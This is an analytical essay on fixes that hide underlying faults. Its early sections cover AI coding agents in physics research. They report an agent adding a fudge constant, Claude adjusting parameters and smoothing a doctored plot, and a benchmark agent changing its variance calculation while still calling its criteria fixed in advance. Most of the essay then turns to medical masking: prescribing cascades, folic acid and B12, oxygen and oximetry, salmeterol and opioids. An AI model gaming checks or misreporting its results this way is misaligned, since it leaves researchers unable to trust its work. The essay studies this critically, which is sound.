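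Zhao and colleagues offer some support for a limit of this kind. Agents that recovered from a serious mistake typically needed 5 steps, while failed attempts at recovery typically ran to 12. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent should stop and rethink once a repair has gone on much longer than successful ones usually do. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because harder mistakes take longer to fix whatever the agent does. A strict limit would cut off some slow repairs that were going to work. Sending the case to a person, as Nguyen suggests, would do less harm than abandoning it.

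Catching this kind of fault may not always require a person. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to discover the law of motion in a simulated world with three hidden kinds of particle. It made two runs, fitting twelve successive laws in each. In the first run, its error was always more than twenty times the noise in the data. In the second, software showed the agent after each experiment how badly its current law fitted its own data and which conditions it had not yet explored. The agent had to acknowledge both in a sentence before continuing. In round four, it wrote that the error was far above the noise and that it would test for missing structure instead of collecting more of the same data. It then gave each kind of particle its own strength, and the error fell from 19.6 to about twice the noise.

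Nobody had given that agent a hint about the physics, which counts against the idea that only an expert can get an agent out of a wrong design. However, He and colleagues present this as a single worked example. They also found that when they put the same readings at the top of the prompt, the agent never mentioned them during an entire run. The CLAX-PT agent could also see its errors for 33 sessions. Requiring an agent to respond to the figures may matter more than showing them to it.

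### Right numbers for the wrong reasons

Nguyen distinguishes predictive adequacy, getting the right numbers, from explanatory correctness, getting them for the right reasons. The constant 0.27 gave the right numbers without a correct explanation. According to Nguyen, the agent compared outputs with targets, while the physicist asked whether the mechanism behind the outputs made sense. Nguyen argues that only the physicist's question can expose a wrong mechanism that produces the right numbers.

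Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for the same gap in 28 runs of a different task. Agents had to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light reaches a detector. Four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and three of eight with two other models, used wrong reasoning to reach a result that looked right.

In three of the Opus runs, the agents mistook a difference in the amount of light for a difference in how sharply it arrived. They measured the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's own time span. With the particle passing 10 metres from the detector, the share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons in the runs' own data, and the agents explained this clear separation by saying that electrons produce a sharper early burst. At 25 metres, both shares were 0.51. When Eulig recomputed the 10-metre data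 with a fixed window of one nanosecond, muons had the larger early share, 0.37 against 0.17, which contradicts that explanation. Electron events contain far more light, so a few late arrivals stretch the time span and push the rest of the light into its first quarter.

Eulig proposes a simple check, testing the agent's claim under neighbouring conditions, which flags claims that are too broad. Eulig found the remaining cases only by recomputing the result with a measure already known to be sound, and a researcher working on a new problem won't have such a measure.

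A reference answer can give a false impression of how well somebody is checking. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models look for mistakes in 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions. When the models also received the correct final answer, they caught about 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They showed no sign of improvement on faulty solutions that ended in the right answer, where the estimated change was a fall of 8 points, with an interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. The models given the answer were largely checking conclusions, which fits what happened with CLAX-PT, though the estimate is rough because only 24 solutions were of the second kind.

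The closest parallel to Nguyen's account is an earlier one, *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026). In December 2025, Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation that took 270 sessions. The model adjusted parameters to make plots match. When Schwartz questioned a suspicious term, the model replied that it had been "just masking the problem". For one plot, it left out a source of uncertainty that it considered too large and then smoothed the curve.

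The paper's central formula was also wrong, because the model had carried it over from a different physical system. The model could not find this error itself. Schwartz spent hours working out which part needed to be derived again, and the model corrected the formula once told. The final plot looks much like the earlier one that the model had doctored, so a reviewer looking only at the plots would have had no reason to prefer the correct one.

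### The quality of the record

Nguyen's account covers one project, one supervisor and one field. The session transcripts were no longer on the computer when Nguyen audited the work. The surviving development log lists technical fixes but not who suggested them, so the attributions rely on Nguyen's memory, cross-checked against the agent's own review of the log.

Nguyen sorted the supervised work into 15 events, and says that the agent resolved ten alone, two with the help of a physicist's remark, and three not at all. The total is a judgement call, and 13 or 14 would also be defensible. A second pass through the same log classified the kind of intervention the same way in 12 of the 15 cases. One of the three disagreements was over whether a general prompt to reconsider had come before the physics hint in the redesign, so the failure of that prompt is one of the less certain parts of the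 account. Nguyen rates only two events with high confidence, the introduction and the removal of 0.27.

It is also unclear why the hint worked. Nguyen did not try pointing the agent to the right branch of CLASS-PT without any physics, and acknowledges that a better search of the code might have been enough. Because Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, we can't tell from the record how often the physicist's instinct would have been worse than the agent's.

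### Later projects and newer models

Nobody seems to have published a replication or a detailed reply. Several projects from later in 2026 ran into similar trouble. *Aether.jl* (Ho, 2026) describes a program for simulating gas and magnetic fields in space that agents wrote in 60 logged sessions in July and August. A person had to intervene in 40 of them. In one of those 40, the agent adapted a published method designed to stay accurate when gas moves slowly. The new code passed the standard tests, which involve shock waves, even though a missing pressure term cancelled the correction that made the method worth using. Finding the omission took a line-by-line comparison with the original paper.

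Ho has a person and an agent first settle the design of each module in a session where neither writes code. An agent that later needs to depart from the design must stop and ask. A person also approves the tolerance of every test, since an agent can otherwise make a test pass by widening the error it allows. In 12 of the 60 sessions, a person steered or overruled the agent at the design stage. A design session like this could have prevented CLAX-PT's long stall if the physicist had asked about the damping then.

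Other evidence from newer models is thinner. In *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a benchmark of 119 repairs to scientific software, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, solved fewer than half of the tasks on its first attempt. Surface-level repair was one recurring reason for failure. In one run from *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on open research problems, the results broke a limit the agent had set on their variance. The agent then changed how it calculated the variance and still described all its criteria as fixed in advance. This resembles the 0.27 case, except that here the agent changed the calculation and not the result. The benchmark's analysis attributes this to lenient self-checking and does not call it deliberate.

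The project closest to CLAX-PT in subject is *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026), which takes the theory of galaxy clustering a step further. Its author used Claude models up to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 for the calculations, giving them more than 8,000 prompts over about 50 sessions, or some 160 per session. With a physicist steering that closely, the newer models had little opportunity to spend 33 sessions on a wrong design, so we can't tell from this project whether they would have.

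## Drugs prescribed for the side effects of other drugs

The constant 0.27 hid one error by adding a second that offset it. Doctors can do something similar when they mistake a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribe a second drug to treat it. In *Optimising drug treatment for elderly people*, Rochon and Gurwitz (1997) call this a *prescribing cascade*, in which the second drug puts the patient at risk of further side effects. Here the fault is the first drug's side effect, and the masking action is the second prescription.

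One example involves metoclopramide, a drug for nausea and stomach complaints that can cause movement problems that look just like Parkinson's disease. Among patients aged 65 or older in New Jersey's Medicaid programme, those taking metoclopramide were about three times as likely as others to start levodopa, a Parkinson's drug (odds ratio 3.09). There was no clear increase at 10 mg a day or less, but above 20 mg a day the odds ratio was 5.25, though with a wide margin of error. One would expect this rise with dose if metoclopramide was causing the symptoms.

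### One patient, three prescriptions

A hypothetical 76-year-old woman has high blood pressure. Her family doctor prescribes amlodipine, a calcium channel blocker, which relaxes the walls of the arteries. This is a sound choice. *Magnitude of and Characteristics Associated With the Treatment of Calcium Channel Blocker–Induced…* (Vouri, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes drugs of this type as a first-line option that protects the heart and needs no routine kidney or blood-salt tests. Her blood pressure falls but stays a little high, so the doctor raises the dose from 5 mg to 10 mg.

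Two months later her ankles are swollen. Amlodipine causes this in 3% to 11% of patients across that range of doses, according to the prescribing information quoted in the BC Provincial Academic Detailing Service's *What is a prescribing cascade?* (2021). The drug moves fluid into the tissues of the legs, but the body as a whole doesn't hold too much fluid. Swollen ankles at 76 can also be a sign of heart failure, so a colleague of the family doctor orders a heart scan and prescribes furosemide, a loop diuretic, which makes the kidneys pass more salt and water. Furosemide is a standard treatment for the fluid that builds up in heart failure, and the patient wants something done about her legs.

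She had no excess fluid to lose, so the furosemide dehydrates her. She feels lightheaded when she stands up, and a blood test shows low potassium. A third doctor prescribes a potassium supplement, which is the right treatment for low potassium. Stopping the furosemide would seem rash while heart failure is still possible.

The woman now takes three drugs, and she would probably need only one if somebody had lowered the amlodipine dose or switched her to a different blood pressure drug. The BC Provincial Academic Detailing Service notes that diuretics are not known to work against this kind of swelling, so the furosemide may not have helped much. The drug can still end the search for a cause, because her record now lists the swelling as under treatment.

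### How often diuretics follow calcium channel blockers

Savage and colleagues (2020) measured the first link in this chain using prescription records from Ontario, Canada. They followed 41,086 people aged 66 or older with high blood pressure who had just started a calcium channel blocker. They compared them with 66,494 people who had started an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker, two other kinds of blood pressure drug, and 231,439 who had started an unrelated drug. The researchers excluded people with heart failure or recent diuretic use. They counted loop diuretics because doctors seldom use them just to lower blood pressure, as Savage explained in an interview reprinted by The Hospitalist (2021).

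Within 90 days, 1.4% of the calcium channel blocker group had received a loop diuretic, compared with 0.7% and 0.5% of the other two groups. The hazard ratios below compare the rates at which people started the diuretic, adjusted for other differences between the groups. A ratio of 2 means twice the rate.

| Days since the new drug | Compared with other blood pressure drugs | Compared with unrelated drugs |
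|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 1.68 | 2.51 |
| 31–60 | 2.26 | 2.99 |
| 61–90 | 2.40 | 3.89 |

The ratios rise over the three months, which fits a side effect that becomes more likely the longer a patient takes the drug. The absolute effect is small, about seven extra diuretic prescriptions for every thousand patients, but it adds up to many people because doctors prescribe drugs like amlodipine to around one in five American adults with high blood pressure.

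Gabapentin and pregabalin, nerve pain drugs known as gabapentinoids, can also make the legs swell. In a Canadian study cited in *Reducing prescribing cascades* (Tejani and Perry, 2025), older adults with new back pain who started one of these drugs went on to take a loop diuretic at 1.44 times the rate of those who didn't. The absolute increase was again 0.7 percentage points.

### What prescription records leave out

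Savage's team knew which drugs people had collected but not who had swollen ankles. Some of the diuretics must have been prescribed for reasons unrelated to the calcium channel blocker, since people in the comparison groups received them too.

Doherty, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Characterising prescribing cascades in older community-dwelling adults attending general practice*, searched for nine well-known cascades in the Netherlands and found 21 apparent cases in 18 patients. A family doctor and a pharmacist then read the medical records and judged only six of the 21 to be real cascades. They confirmed three of the 13 cases in which a diuretic followed a calcium channel blocker. In six of those 13, the patient's doctor had prescribed the diuretic for high blood pressure. An earlier American review of patient charts had confirmed a larger share, 35 of 64.

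The Ontario figures give another rough estimate. Within 90 days, 4.5% of the calcium channel blocker group started a diuretic of any kind, compared with 3.4% of those on other blood pressure drugs. The excess of 1.1 percentage points is about a quarter of the 4.5%, close to the Dutch three in 13. For loop diuretics alone, the excess is half the total. The samples are small, so the match could be luck, but it suggests that treating every such pair of prescriptions as a mistake would often be wrong.

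Even a real cascade can be appropriate treatment. *Assessing the Scope and Appropriateness of Prescribing Cascades* (McCarthy, Visentin and Rochon, 2019) widens the definition to include side effects that the doctor has recognised, and argues that treating one with a second drug is sometimes right. A patient may need the first drug and have no better alternative. In *Kind of blurry* (Farrell, Galley and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of ten patients, a clinician suspected that an 84-year-old man was taking furosemide to treat a side effect of amlodipine. The man also had a narrowed heart valve, and his ankles had previously swollen more on a lower dose of furosemide. His care team judged that he needed the furosemide.

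Evidence of harm has similar limits. Rochon, Austin and colleagues (2023), in *Association of a calcium channel blocker and diuretic prescribing cascade*, matched Ontario patients who got a diuretic after a calcium channel blocker with similar patients who didn't. The first group had more emergency visits and hospital stays over 90 days (hazard ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.43). But matching can only use what the records contain, and patients whose doctors saw a reason for a diuretic may have been sicker to begin with.

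### Why each prescription passes

In the invented case, a pharmacist checking the furosemide prescription finds an ordinary dose and a real indication, the swollen ankles. Many patients safely take amlodipine with furosemide, so the interaction checker, software that looks for dangerous drug combinations, shouldn't flag the pair. To spot the cascade, the pharmacist would need to know that the swelling began after the patient started amlodipine, which a prescription doesn't normally show.

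Growdon, Tjota and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making and Downstream Outcomes of the Gabapentinoid-Diuretic Prescribing Cascade*, read the records of 120 American veterans who had started a gabapentinoid, developed swelling and received a loop diuretic within six months. In 116 cases the doctor had recorded a reason for the diuretic, usually the swelling. Doctors noted the gabapentinoid as a possible cause of the swelling in only four records. In the month before the diuretic, doctors raised the gabapentinoid dose in five patients, lowered it in one and stopped the drug in one. Twenty-two patients had a heart scan.

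These prescriptions are well documented by the usual standard. Doctors may have had suspicions they didn't write down, and the sample excludes every patient whose doctor recognised the side effect and avoided the diuretic. Still, in seven of the same records doctors attributed the swelling to a calcium channel blocker, and in five of those cases they stopped the drug. Growdon and colleagues suggest that doctors have had longer to learn about that side effect.

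The sequence is harder to see when there are several prescribers. In 60% of the veterans' cases, one clinician prescribed the gabapentinoid and another the diuretic. *Evaluating Provider and Pharmacy Discordance* (Ndai, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports different prescribers in 64% of cases where a loop diuretic followed a calcium channel blocker, compared with 55% in the comparison group, where the diuretic followed one of the other blood pressure drugs. Split care therefore seems to add to the problem without being the main cause, and a single prescriber had ordered both drugs in more than a third of the suspect pairs.

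Dividing a patient's care among several clinicians also makes a cascade harder to undo. For *Exploring perceived barriers, facilitators, and team roles in addressing prescribing cascades*, Toenjes, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 16 Canadian doctors, nurse practitioners and pharmacists. The participants disagreed about whose job it was to deal with a cascade, and were especially reluctant to change a drug that another clinician had started. Farrell and colleagues could not confirm many suspected cascades because the records did not show why a drug was started or which of two drugs came first.

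### Questions, lists and whole-list reviews

The oldest remedy, which Rochon and Gurwitz recommend, is for doctors to consider whether each new symptom might be caused by a drug the patient already takes. Some indirect evidence suggests that this works. In *Loop diuretics and subsequent use of urinary symptom medications in older adults*, Growdon, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested what seemed an obvious next step in the chain, in which a diuretic makes a patient urinate more often and a doctor prescribes a bladder or prostate drug. They compared the order in which veterans had started the two drugs. If neither drug led to the other, the two orders should be about equally common, apart from general trends in prescribing. Fewer veterans started the urinary drug after the diuretic (17,735) than before it (25,190), a ratio of 0.74 after adjustment for trends.

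The expected cascade did not appear overall, although there were signs of it in men with heart failure and no earlier urinary diagnosis. One explanation is that doctors know diuretics make people urinate, so they blame the diuretic first. If that is right, cascades are most likely where a side effect is not well known.

Experts have published lists of known cascades to spread that knowledge. In 2022, a panel published ThinkCascades, which has nine entries. *International expert panel's potentially inappropriate prescribing cascades (PIPC) list* (Rochon, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2025) has 65 entries and keeps only six of the original nine. The first panel included the diuretic-to-bladder-drug cascade because its members thought it important, before anyone had studied it closely. A pharmacy computer could easily search for listed drug pairs, but most of its alerts might be false, as most of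 the apparent cascades in the Dutch records were. Doherty and colleagues report that attempts to build such lists into doctors' software have so far had disappointing results.

A medication review covers everything the patient takes. *Appropriateness over Numbers* (2026) describes a five-step version by Scott and colleagues. The reviewer finds out what each drug is for, estimates the patient's overall risk of harm from drugs, weighs each drug's benefit against its harm, ranks the drugs to find the best ones to stop, and withdraws those one at a time while monitoring the patient.

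Tejani and Perry illustrate what a review can find with the case of a 70-year-old woman taking 14 prescription drugs and four supplements. One of the drugs was pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid and can impair the absorption of iron. She was also taking an iron supplement, which can cause indigestion, and indigestion is a reason to prescribe pantoprazole. Each could have been creating the need for the other, and a doctor renewing only one of them would have had no reason to notice.

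The obstacle is a lack of time. Doherty and colleagues cite an estimate that a family doctor with 2,500 patients would need 26.7 hours a day to provide all the care that guidelines recommend.

### Stopping the suspected drug

A doctor can test whether a drug is causing a symptom by stopping the drug, or lowering the dose, and seeing whether the symptom goes away. Doctors call this *dechallenge*. It withdraws or reduces the suspected cause, unlike the zero test on CLAX-PT, which removed the suspected mask. For the woman with swollen ankles, dechallenge means replacing the amlodipine with another blood pressure drug. Stopping the furosemide instead would show whether it was holding the swelling down, but not what had caused the swelling.

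An 82-year-old woman in Farrell and colleagues' study had severe diarrhoea for years. Doctors diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome and gave her loperamide, and she gave up teaching art because she always had to be near a bathroom. Eventually a specialist asked her to stop two diabetes drugs, metformin and sitagliptin. The diarrhoea went away and she no longer needed loperamide, but she had to start insulin in place of the diabetes drugs. Because she stopped both, it is unclear which one was responsible.

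Changing two drugs at once can make it impossible to tell which change helped. In one of the veterans' cases, a clinician did suspect that gabapentin was causing the swelling, but tapered it off while starting furosemide. The swelling went down. Three months later the man was off gabapentin but still taking furosemide, and nobody could tell from that result whether he had ever needed the furosemide.

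### Whether patients do better

*Deprescribing*, the planned reduction or stopping of drugs that do more harm than good, has been studied extensively, with modest results. The largest synthesis described in *Appropriateness over Numbers* pooled 259 studies with more than 300,000 older adults. Deprescribing did not significantly change the number of deaths (odds ratio 0.96, interval 0.84 to 1.09) or falls (odds ratio 0.88). *Impact of Deprescribing Among Older Adults in Primary Care Settings* (2026) covers only randomised trials and reports slightly better results. Medication reviews reduced falls, but they reduced hospital stays only in some versions of the analysis, and three trials that measured quality of life found no improvement.

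Stopping drugs doesn't appear to be dangerous on average either, though the certainty of the evidence on deaths is very low. *Deprescribing preventive medications in older adults* (2026) covers people with advanced frailty, dementia or a short time to live. In the randomised trials, their risk of death was almost the same whether or not they stopped the drugs (risk ratio 0.98, interval 0.81 to 1.19).

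These averages are weak evidence about cascades in particular. A deprescribing trial may count both a cholesterol drug that a dying patient no longer needs and a diuretic that a patient never needed, and the benefits of stopping each could be quite different. How a review is organised may also matter. Doherty and colleagues cite a more encouraging Dutch project that placed pharmacists inside general practices. Doctors there acted on 83% of the pharmacists' recommendations, and patients had fewer medication-related hospital stays than under usual care.

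The most direct attempt to reverse cascades was a very small study with two Amsterdam pharmacies, *Pharmacy-led interventions to reverse and prevent prescribing cascades in primary care*, by Mohammad, Hugtenburg and colleagues (2025). They searched for ten known cascades and found 243 patients who had received both drugs of a pair. After closer screening, 24 still looked like possible cases. The pharmacists took eight of these to the prescriber, who agreed to change treatment in three. One patient switched from a calcium channel blocker to an ACE inhibitor, and two stopped taking ACE inhibitors that had been making them cough. The three cascades had lasted between three months and two years.

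All this took 6.3 hours. Mohammad and colleagues estimate that it cost €213 in labour and saved €445, assuming each cascade would otherwise have continued for another year. The study had no control group. For the other five patients, the prescriber preferred to wait and see, and the study did not follow them up.

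## Treatments that improve the sign a doctor is watching

Even without a chain of prescriptions, a single sound treatment can hide an illness if it improves the sign the doctor uses to judge the patient's condition. Doctors have long suspected several common treatments of doing this, and they were right about folic acid, oxygen and, under some conditions, a widely used asthma drug. They seem to have been mostly wrong about painkillers for severe abdominal pain, and many patients went without relief as a result.

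### Folic acid and vitamin B12

Bone marrow needs folate, a B vitamin, to make DNA for new blood cells. It also needs vitamin B12, because without it the body's folate gets stuck in a form that the marrow can't use. A shortage of either vitamin therefore causes the same anaemia, with too few red cells, many of them too large. Folic acid, the synthetic form of folate, enters the marrow's chemistry by a different route, so the marrow can use it even without B12, as Miller, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *Excess Folic Acid and Vitamin B12 Deficiency*.

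The nerves need B12 too, and folic acid cannot replace it there. A patient whose blood has recovered can still develop numb hands and feet, an unsteady walk and, in the worst cases, paralysis. The fault is the lack of B12, and the anaemia doctors were watching is only a symptom of it.

The best evidence for this comes from pernicious anaemia, an autoimmune disease that stops the gut from absorbing B12. *Folic acid and neural tube defects* reports that synthetic folic acid became available in 1945, three years before anyone isolated B12. Doctors were then treating the disease with liver extract, and many switched patients to folic acid or started new patients on it.

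The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) went back to these cases when it reviewed the safe limit for folate. EFSA's *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for folate* (2023) covers 16 case series with about 300 patients in all, most of them on 5 to 20 mg of folic acid a day. At first their blood counts usually held steady or improved. One series, from 1950, followed 70 patients on 5 mg a day for three and a half years:

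| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Stayed well | 12 |
| Relapse in the nerves only | 23 |
| Relapse in the blood only | 23 |
| Relapse in both | 9 |
| Sore tongue or weight loss | 3 |

A doctor who checked only blood counts would have found nothing wrong in 23 of the 32 patients whose nerves relapsed. Folic acid also delayed the blood relapse, and so the warning, until after nerve damage had begun. With folic acid, nerves typically relapsed within two years and blood within three, whereas the blood of untreated patients typically relapsed within one. In several of the cases that EFSA reviewed, the damage was permanent by the time the patient got liver extract or B12.

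A more recent case is harder to interpret. In 1997 Charles Brantigan, a physician in Denver, wrote to the medical journal *JAMA* about his wife, who had taken folate supplements. She developed advanced nerve damage from B12 deficiency, and her doctors, though competent, were not alerted to it because she had no anaemia. But *Biological, dietetic and pharmacological properties of vitamin B9* reports that about 30% of patients with B12 deficiency have no anaemia, so the supplements may not have been the reason she had none.

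### Whether folic acid also makes the deficiency worse

Folic acid can correct this anaemia, at least for a while, but there is disagreement over whether it also speeds up the nerve damage. If it does, the treatment worsens the fault as well as hiding it, much as retries can overload a component that is already failing. Britain's Committee on Toxicity notes that official bodies have disagreed on this point. The US Institute of Medicine was mainly worried that folic acid might bring on or worsen nerve damage, while the European and British committees were worried that it would hide the diagnosis. All three arrived at the same limit of 1 mg a day.

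*Safety of folic acid* explains that the Institute of Medicine based the American limit on a count of cases. The Institute found more than 100 reports of worsening nerve damage at doses of 5 mg a day or more, and only about eight at lower doses. It took 5 mg as the lowest harmful dose and divided by five to be safe.

Wald, Morris and Blakemore (2018), in *Public health failure in the prevention of neural tube defects*, re-examined the same 23 studies and counted the patients who had taken each dose. Nerve damage developed in 8 of the 12 patients who had taken less than 5 mg (67%) and in 147 of the 279 who had taken 5 mg or more (53%). There were more cases at high doses because far more patients had taken them. Twelve patients are too few to show that low doses are equally risky (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 90%), but the correction removes the reason for thinking that harm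 begins at 5 mg.

A second argument against the view that folic acid worsens B12 deficiency comes from patients who never took it. *Does folic acid harm people with vitamin B12 deficiency?* (1995) reviews clinical studies from before doctors had liver extract or B12, and concludes that untreated patients often deteriorated as fast as those given folic acid. If so, the lack of B12 is enough to explain the cases from the 1940s and 1950s.

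The evidence on the other side is mostly indirect. In one experiment that EFSA describes, researchers fed nine monkeys a diet without B12 and gave three of them folic acid. Damage to the visual pathway appeared after 33 months in those three and after 37 to 53 months in the others. But none of the monkeys became anaemic, so they were an imperfect model of the human disease.

Miller and colleagues rely mainly on population surveys. Older people with low B12 and high folate tend to do worse on cognitive tests than people with only low B12, and their blood contains more methylmalonic acid, which builds up when cells are short of B12. Miller and colleagues suggest that folic acid sets off a burst of blood cell production, which draws the active form of B12 into the marrow and away from the nerves. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

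Surveys like these can't separate cause from effect, since a lack of B12 may itself alter the amount of folate in the blood. *Plasma Methylmalonic Acid Concentration in Folic Acid–Supplemented Depressed Patients* (Carter, Zenasni and colleagues, 2021) analysed data on 177 people with low or borderline B12 from a randomised trial. Of these, 92 had received 5 mg of folic acid a day for 12 weeks and 85 a placebo. Among the 135 with comparable methylmalonic acid data, the difference between the groups was −0.01 micromoles per litre, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.04. The average level was about 0.3, so a large effect is unlikely.

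The trial excluded the people at risk, those with the lowest B12, and its participants' average age was only 46. Carter and colleagues point out that a trial in people with a clear deficiency would be unethical. EFSA puts the probability that folic acid worsens the nerve damage at 15% to 50%. Masking is therefore the better-supported explanation, and it had serious consequences for the patients in the table.

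### Oxygen and the pulse oximeter

Supplemental oxygen can hide a failure within the lungs, whereas with folic acid the symptom and the damage are in different parts of the body. A pulse oximeter, a clip usually worn on a finger, estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Nurses and doctors often use it to watch patients given sedatives or opioids, which can slow breathing dangerously.

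Breathing brings in oxygen and removes carbon dioxide. If a patient breathes half as much air as normal, the carbon dioxide in the blood roughly doubles after a while. The standard equation for the oxygen pressure in the lungs, at sea level and in millimetres of mercury, is:

oxygen pressure = F × 713 − (carbon dioxide pressure / 0.8)

F is the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient inhales, which is 0.21 for ordinary room air. The 713 is atmospheric pressure minus water vapour, and 0.8 is the usual ratio of carbon dioxide produced to oxygen used. The equation gives these figures for a patient whose breathing gradually fails:

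| Breathing, compared with normal | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen pressure on room air | Oxygen pressure on 30% oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 100 | 164 |
| 67% | 60 | 75 | 139 |
| 50% | 80 | 50 | 114 |
| 40% | 100 | 25 | 89 |

As a rule of thumb, the oximeter reads above 90% as long as the oxygen pressure is above about 60 mmHg. On room air, the patient falls below that pressure before breathing has dropped by half, and the alarm sounds. On 30% oxygen, a modest supplement, the reading still looks acceptable when breathing has fallen to 40% of normal and carbon dioxide has risen to two and a half times its usual level.

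Fu and colleagues reported the effect in 2004 in *Supplemental Oxygen Impairs Detection of Hypoventilation by Pulse Oximetry*. Hypoventilation means breathing too little to clear carbon dioxide. Sinai EM, a teaching site for emergency doctors, cites the paper and warns that a patient on oxygen may be close to respiratory arrest by the time the oximeter reads below 90%.

The online shop's retries left a trace of the fault, because the number of attempts rose as the component got worse. But the flow of oxygen stays where the nurse set it as a patient's breathing declines, and it hides a large decline as well as it hides a small one.

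One remedy is to withhold the treatment that improves the sign. An article in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2004) advises doctors who are not anaesthetists to give sedatives slowly to a patient breathing room air, without extra oxygen. They then stop giving more when the oximeter reading falls. This keeps the oximeter useful as a measure of breathing, but the patient has less oxygen in reserve if breathing stops.

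### Salmeterol and inflamed airways

In asthma the airways are inflamed, and the muscle around them tightens. Inhaled corticosteroids reduce the inflammation. Salmeterol, a long-acting bronchodilator, relaxes the muscle, so the patient breathes more easily whether or not the inflammation has changed. Patients and doctors mostly judge asthma by symptoms and by how hard the patient can blow, and salmeterol improves both.

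McIvor and colleagues (1998), in *Potential Masking Effects of Salmeterol on Airway Inflammation in Asthma*, tested whether salmeterol could hide a decline. They recruited 13 people who needed at least 1,500 micrograms of inhaled steroid a day, a high dose. Each took salmeterol in one phase and a placebo in the other. In each phase, the researchers cut the steroid dose every week until the patient's asthma flared up or the dose reached zero. Between phases, patients returned to their original dose for four weeks to recover.

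The patients kept diaries of their symptoms and blowing tests. Every week the researchers also measured lung function and counted the eosinophils in the patients' sputum. Eosinophils are white blood cells that gather in inflamed airways.

| Average result | Salmeterol | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in steroid dose | 87% | 69% |
| Eosinophils in sputum in the week before a flare-up | 19.9% | 9.3% |
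| Patients with more than 10% eosinophils before a flare-up | 5 | 2 |

The last two rows show that inflammation built up while symptoms and lung function stayed stable, and that with salmeterol the inflammation got about twice as far before the patient or the researchers could tell. Part of the difference probably arose because patients on salmeterol had reached lower steroid doses by then. But they reached those doses only because they still felt well, which is how masking would do harm in practice. A doctor who saw only the first row might conclude that salmeterol lets patients manage with less steroid.

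The study was very small, eosinophil counts varied widely between patients, and the problem was created deliberately by withdrawing the steroid. In *An antiinflammatory effect of salmeterol, a long-acting β2 agonist*, Li, Ward and colleagues (1999) examined airway samples from a placebo-controlled trial of 50 patients to see whether adding such a drug to inhaled steroids lets inflammation rise. They found that inflammation fell instead. Adding salmeterol to a steady dose of steroid therefore looks safe in this respect. The risk comes when someone reduces the steroid because the patient feels better, or never prescribes one.

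Official advice later moved away from using bronchodilators alone. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration required warnings against taking long-acting bronchodilators for asthma without a drug such as an inhaled steroid. In 2019 the Global Initiative for Asthma, which publishes widely used guidelines, stopped recommending short-acting ones as the only treatment. Both changes were based mainly on evidence about severe attacks and deaths, so neither shows that masking caused those outcomes. They still make masking less dangerous, because a patient who takes the two drugs together also gets treatment for the inflammation.

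### Painkillers and the acute abdomen

When someone has sudden, severe abdominal pain, a surgeon presses on the abdomen to find out where it hurts and whether the muscles tense. This helps distinguish appendicitis, which may need an operation, from conditions that don't. Morphine dulls pain, so it seemed obvious that it would also dull these signs, and for decades surgeons withheld it until they had a diagnosis. Their reasoning was at least as plausible as the reasoning about salmeterol.

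Several research teams eventually tested it by randomly giving such patients either an opioid or a placebo before the diagnosis. Kripke, in *Cochrane Briefs*, summarises an early review of six of these trials, which included 699 patients. Most compared 5 to 15 mg of morphine with the same volume of salt water. The groups did not differ significantly in examination findings, wrong diagnoses or errors in treatment decisions. The trials had too little information on whether opioids delayed surgery.

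Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later updated that work in *The use of analgesia for acute abdominal pain*. The review includes eight trials, with 922 patients according to TheNNT's *Opiate Analgesia for Acute Abdominal Pain*. Opioids made patients more comfortable and did not increase the risk of a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision.

Another review, by Ranji and colleagues (2006), covered 12 trials and came to a slightly different conclusion. Relias Media's *Opioids for Acute Abdominal Pain* reports that the review found opioids may well change what the surgeon feels when examining the patient, but found no significant increase in management errors. A treatment can blunt a sign without misleading anyone, presumably because surgeons also have scans and blood tests and can re-examine the patient an hour later.

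These trials can't rule out a small effect. If half of the 922 patients had received opioids and doctors had made the wrong decision in 10% of cases, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about four percentage points. A rise in errors from 10% to 12% could easily have gone unnoticed, though it would still be far smaller than the surgeons had feared.

Surgeons were slow to change their habits. *Treatment of acute abdominal pain in the emergency room*, a review of work published up to 2011, reports that doctors still tended to withhold pain relief before the diagnosis, despite the trials. *To Use or Not to Use Opioid Analgesia for Acute Abdominal Pain* (Gavriilidis, de'Angelis and Tobias, 2019) describes many doctors as still reluctant to give opioids. Its pooled analysis found no significant difference in pain between patients who got opioids and those who didn't,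 which is hard to reconcile with the Cochrane result. Practice has shifted at least in American emergency departments, where 44% to 59% of these patients receive an opioid, according to TheNNT.

### The price of a precaution

Doctors could not tell from a plausible mechanism alone which of these treatments would mislead them. In the salmeterol study, a measurement that the drug did not directly control got worse while the usual signs stayed steady. In the folic acid cases, patients lost feeling in their feet while their blood counts were normal. The surgeons had a sensible theory but no comparable evidence, and for a long time they did not count the pain as a harm of acting on that theory.

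The folic acid limit raises the same issue on a larger scale. Folic acid taken around conception prevents most cases of spina bifida and anencephaly, severe birth defects that affect one or two pregnancies in every thousand. In a trial published in 1991, a daily dose of 4 mg prevented about 80% of them. Women can easily miss taking a pill before pregnancy, and in a study of almost half a million women in England, only 31% had taken folic acid before becoming pregnant. By October 2017, 81 countries required millers to add folic acid to flour, but no country in the European Union did.

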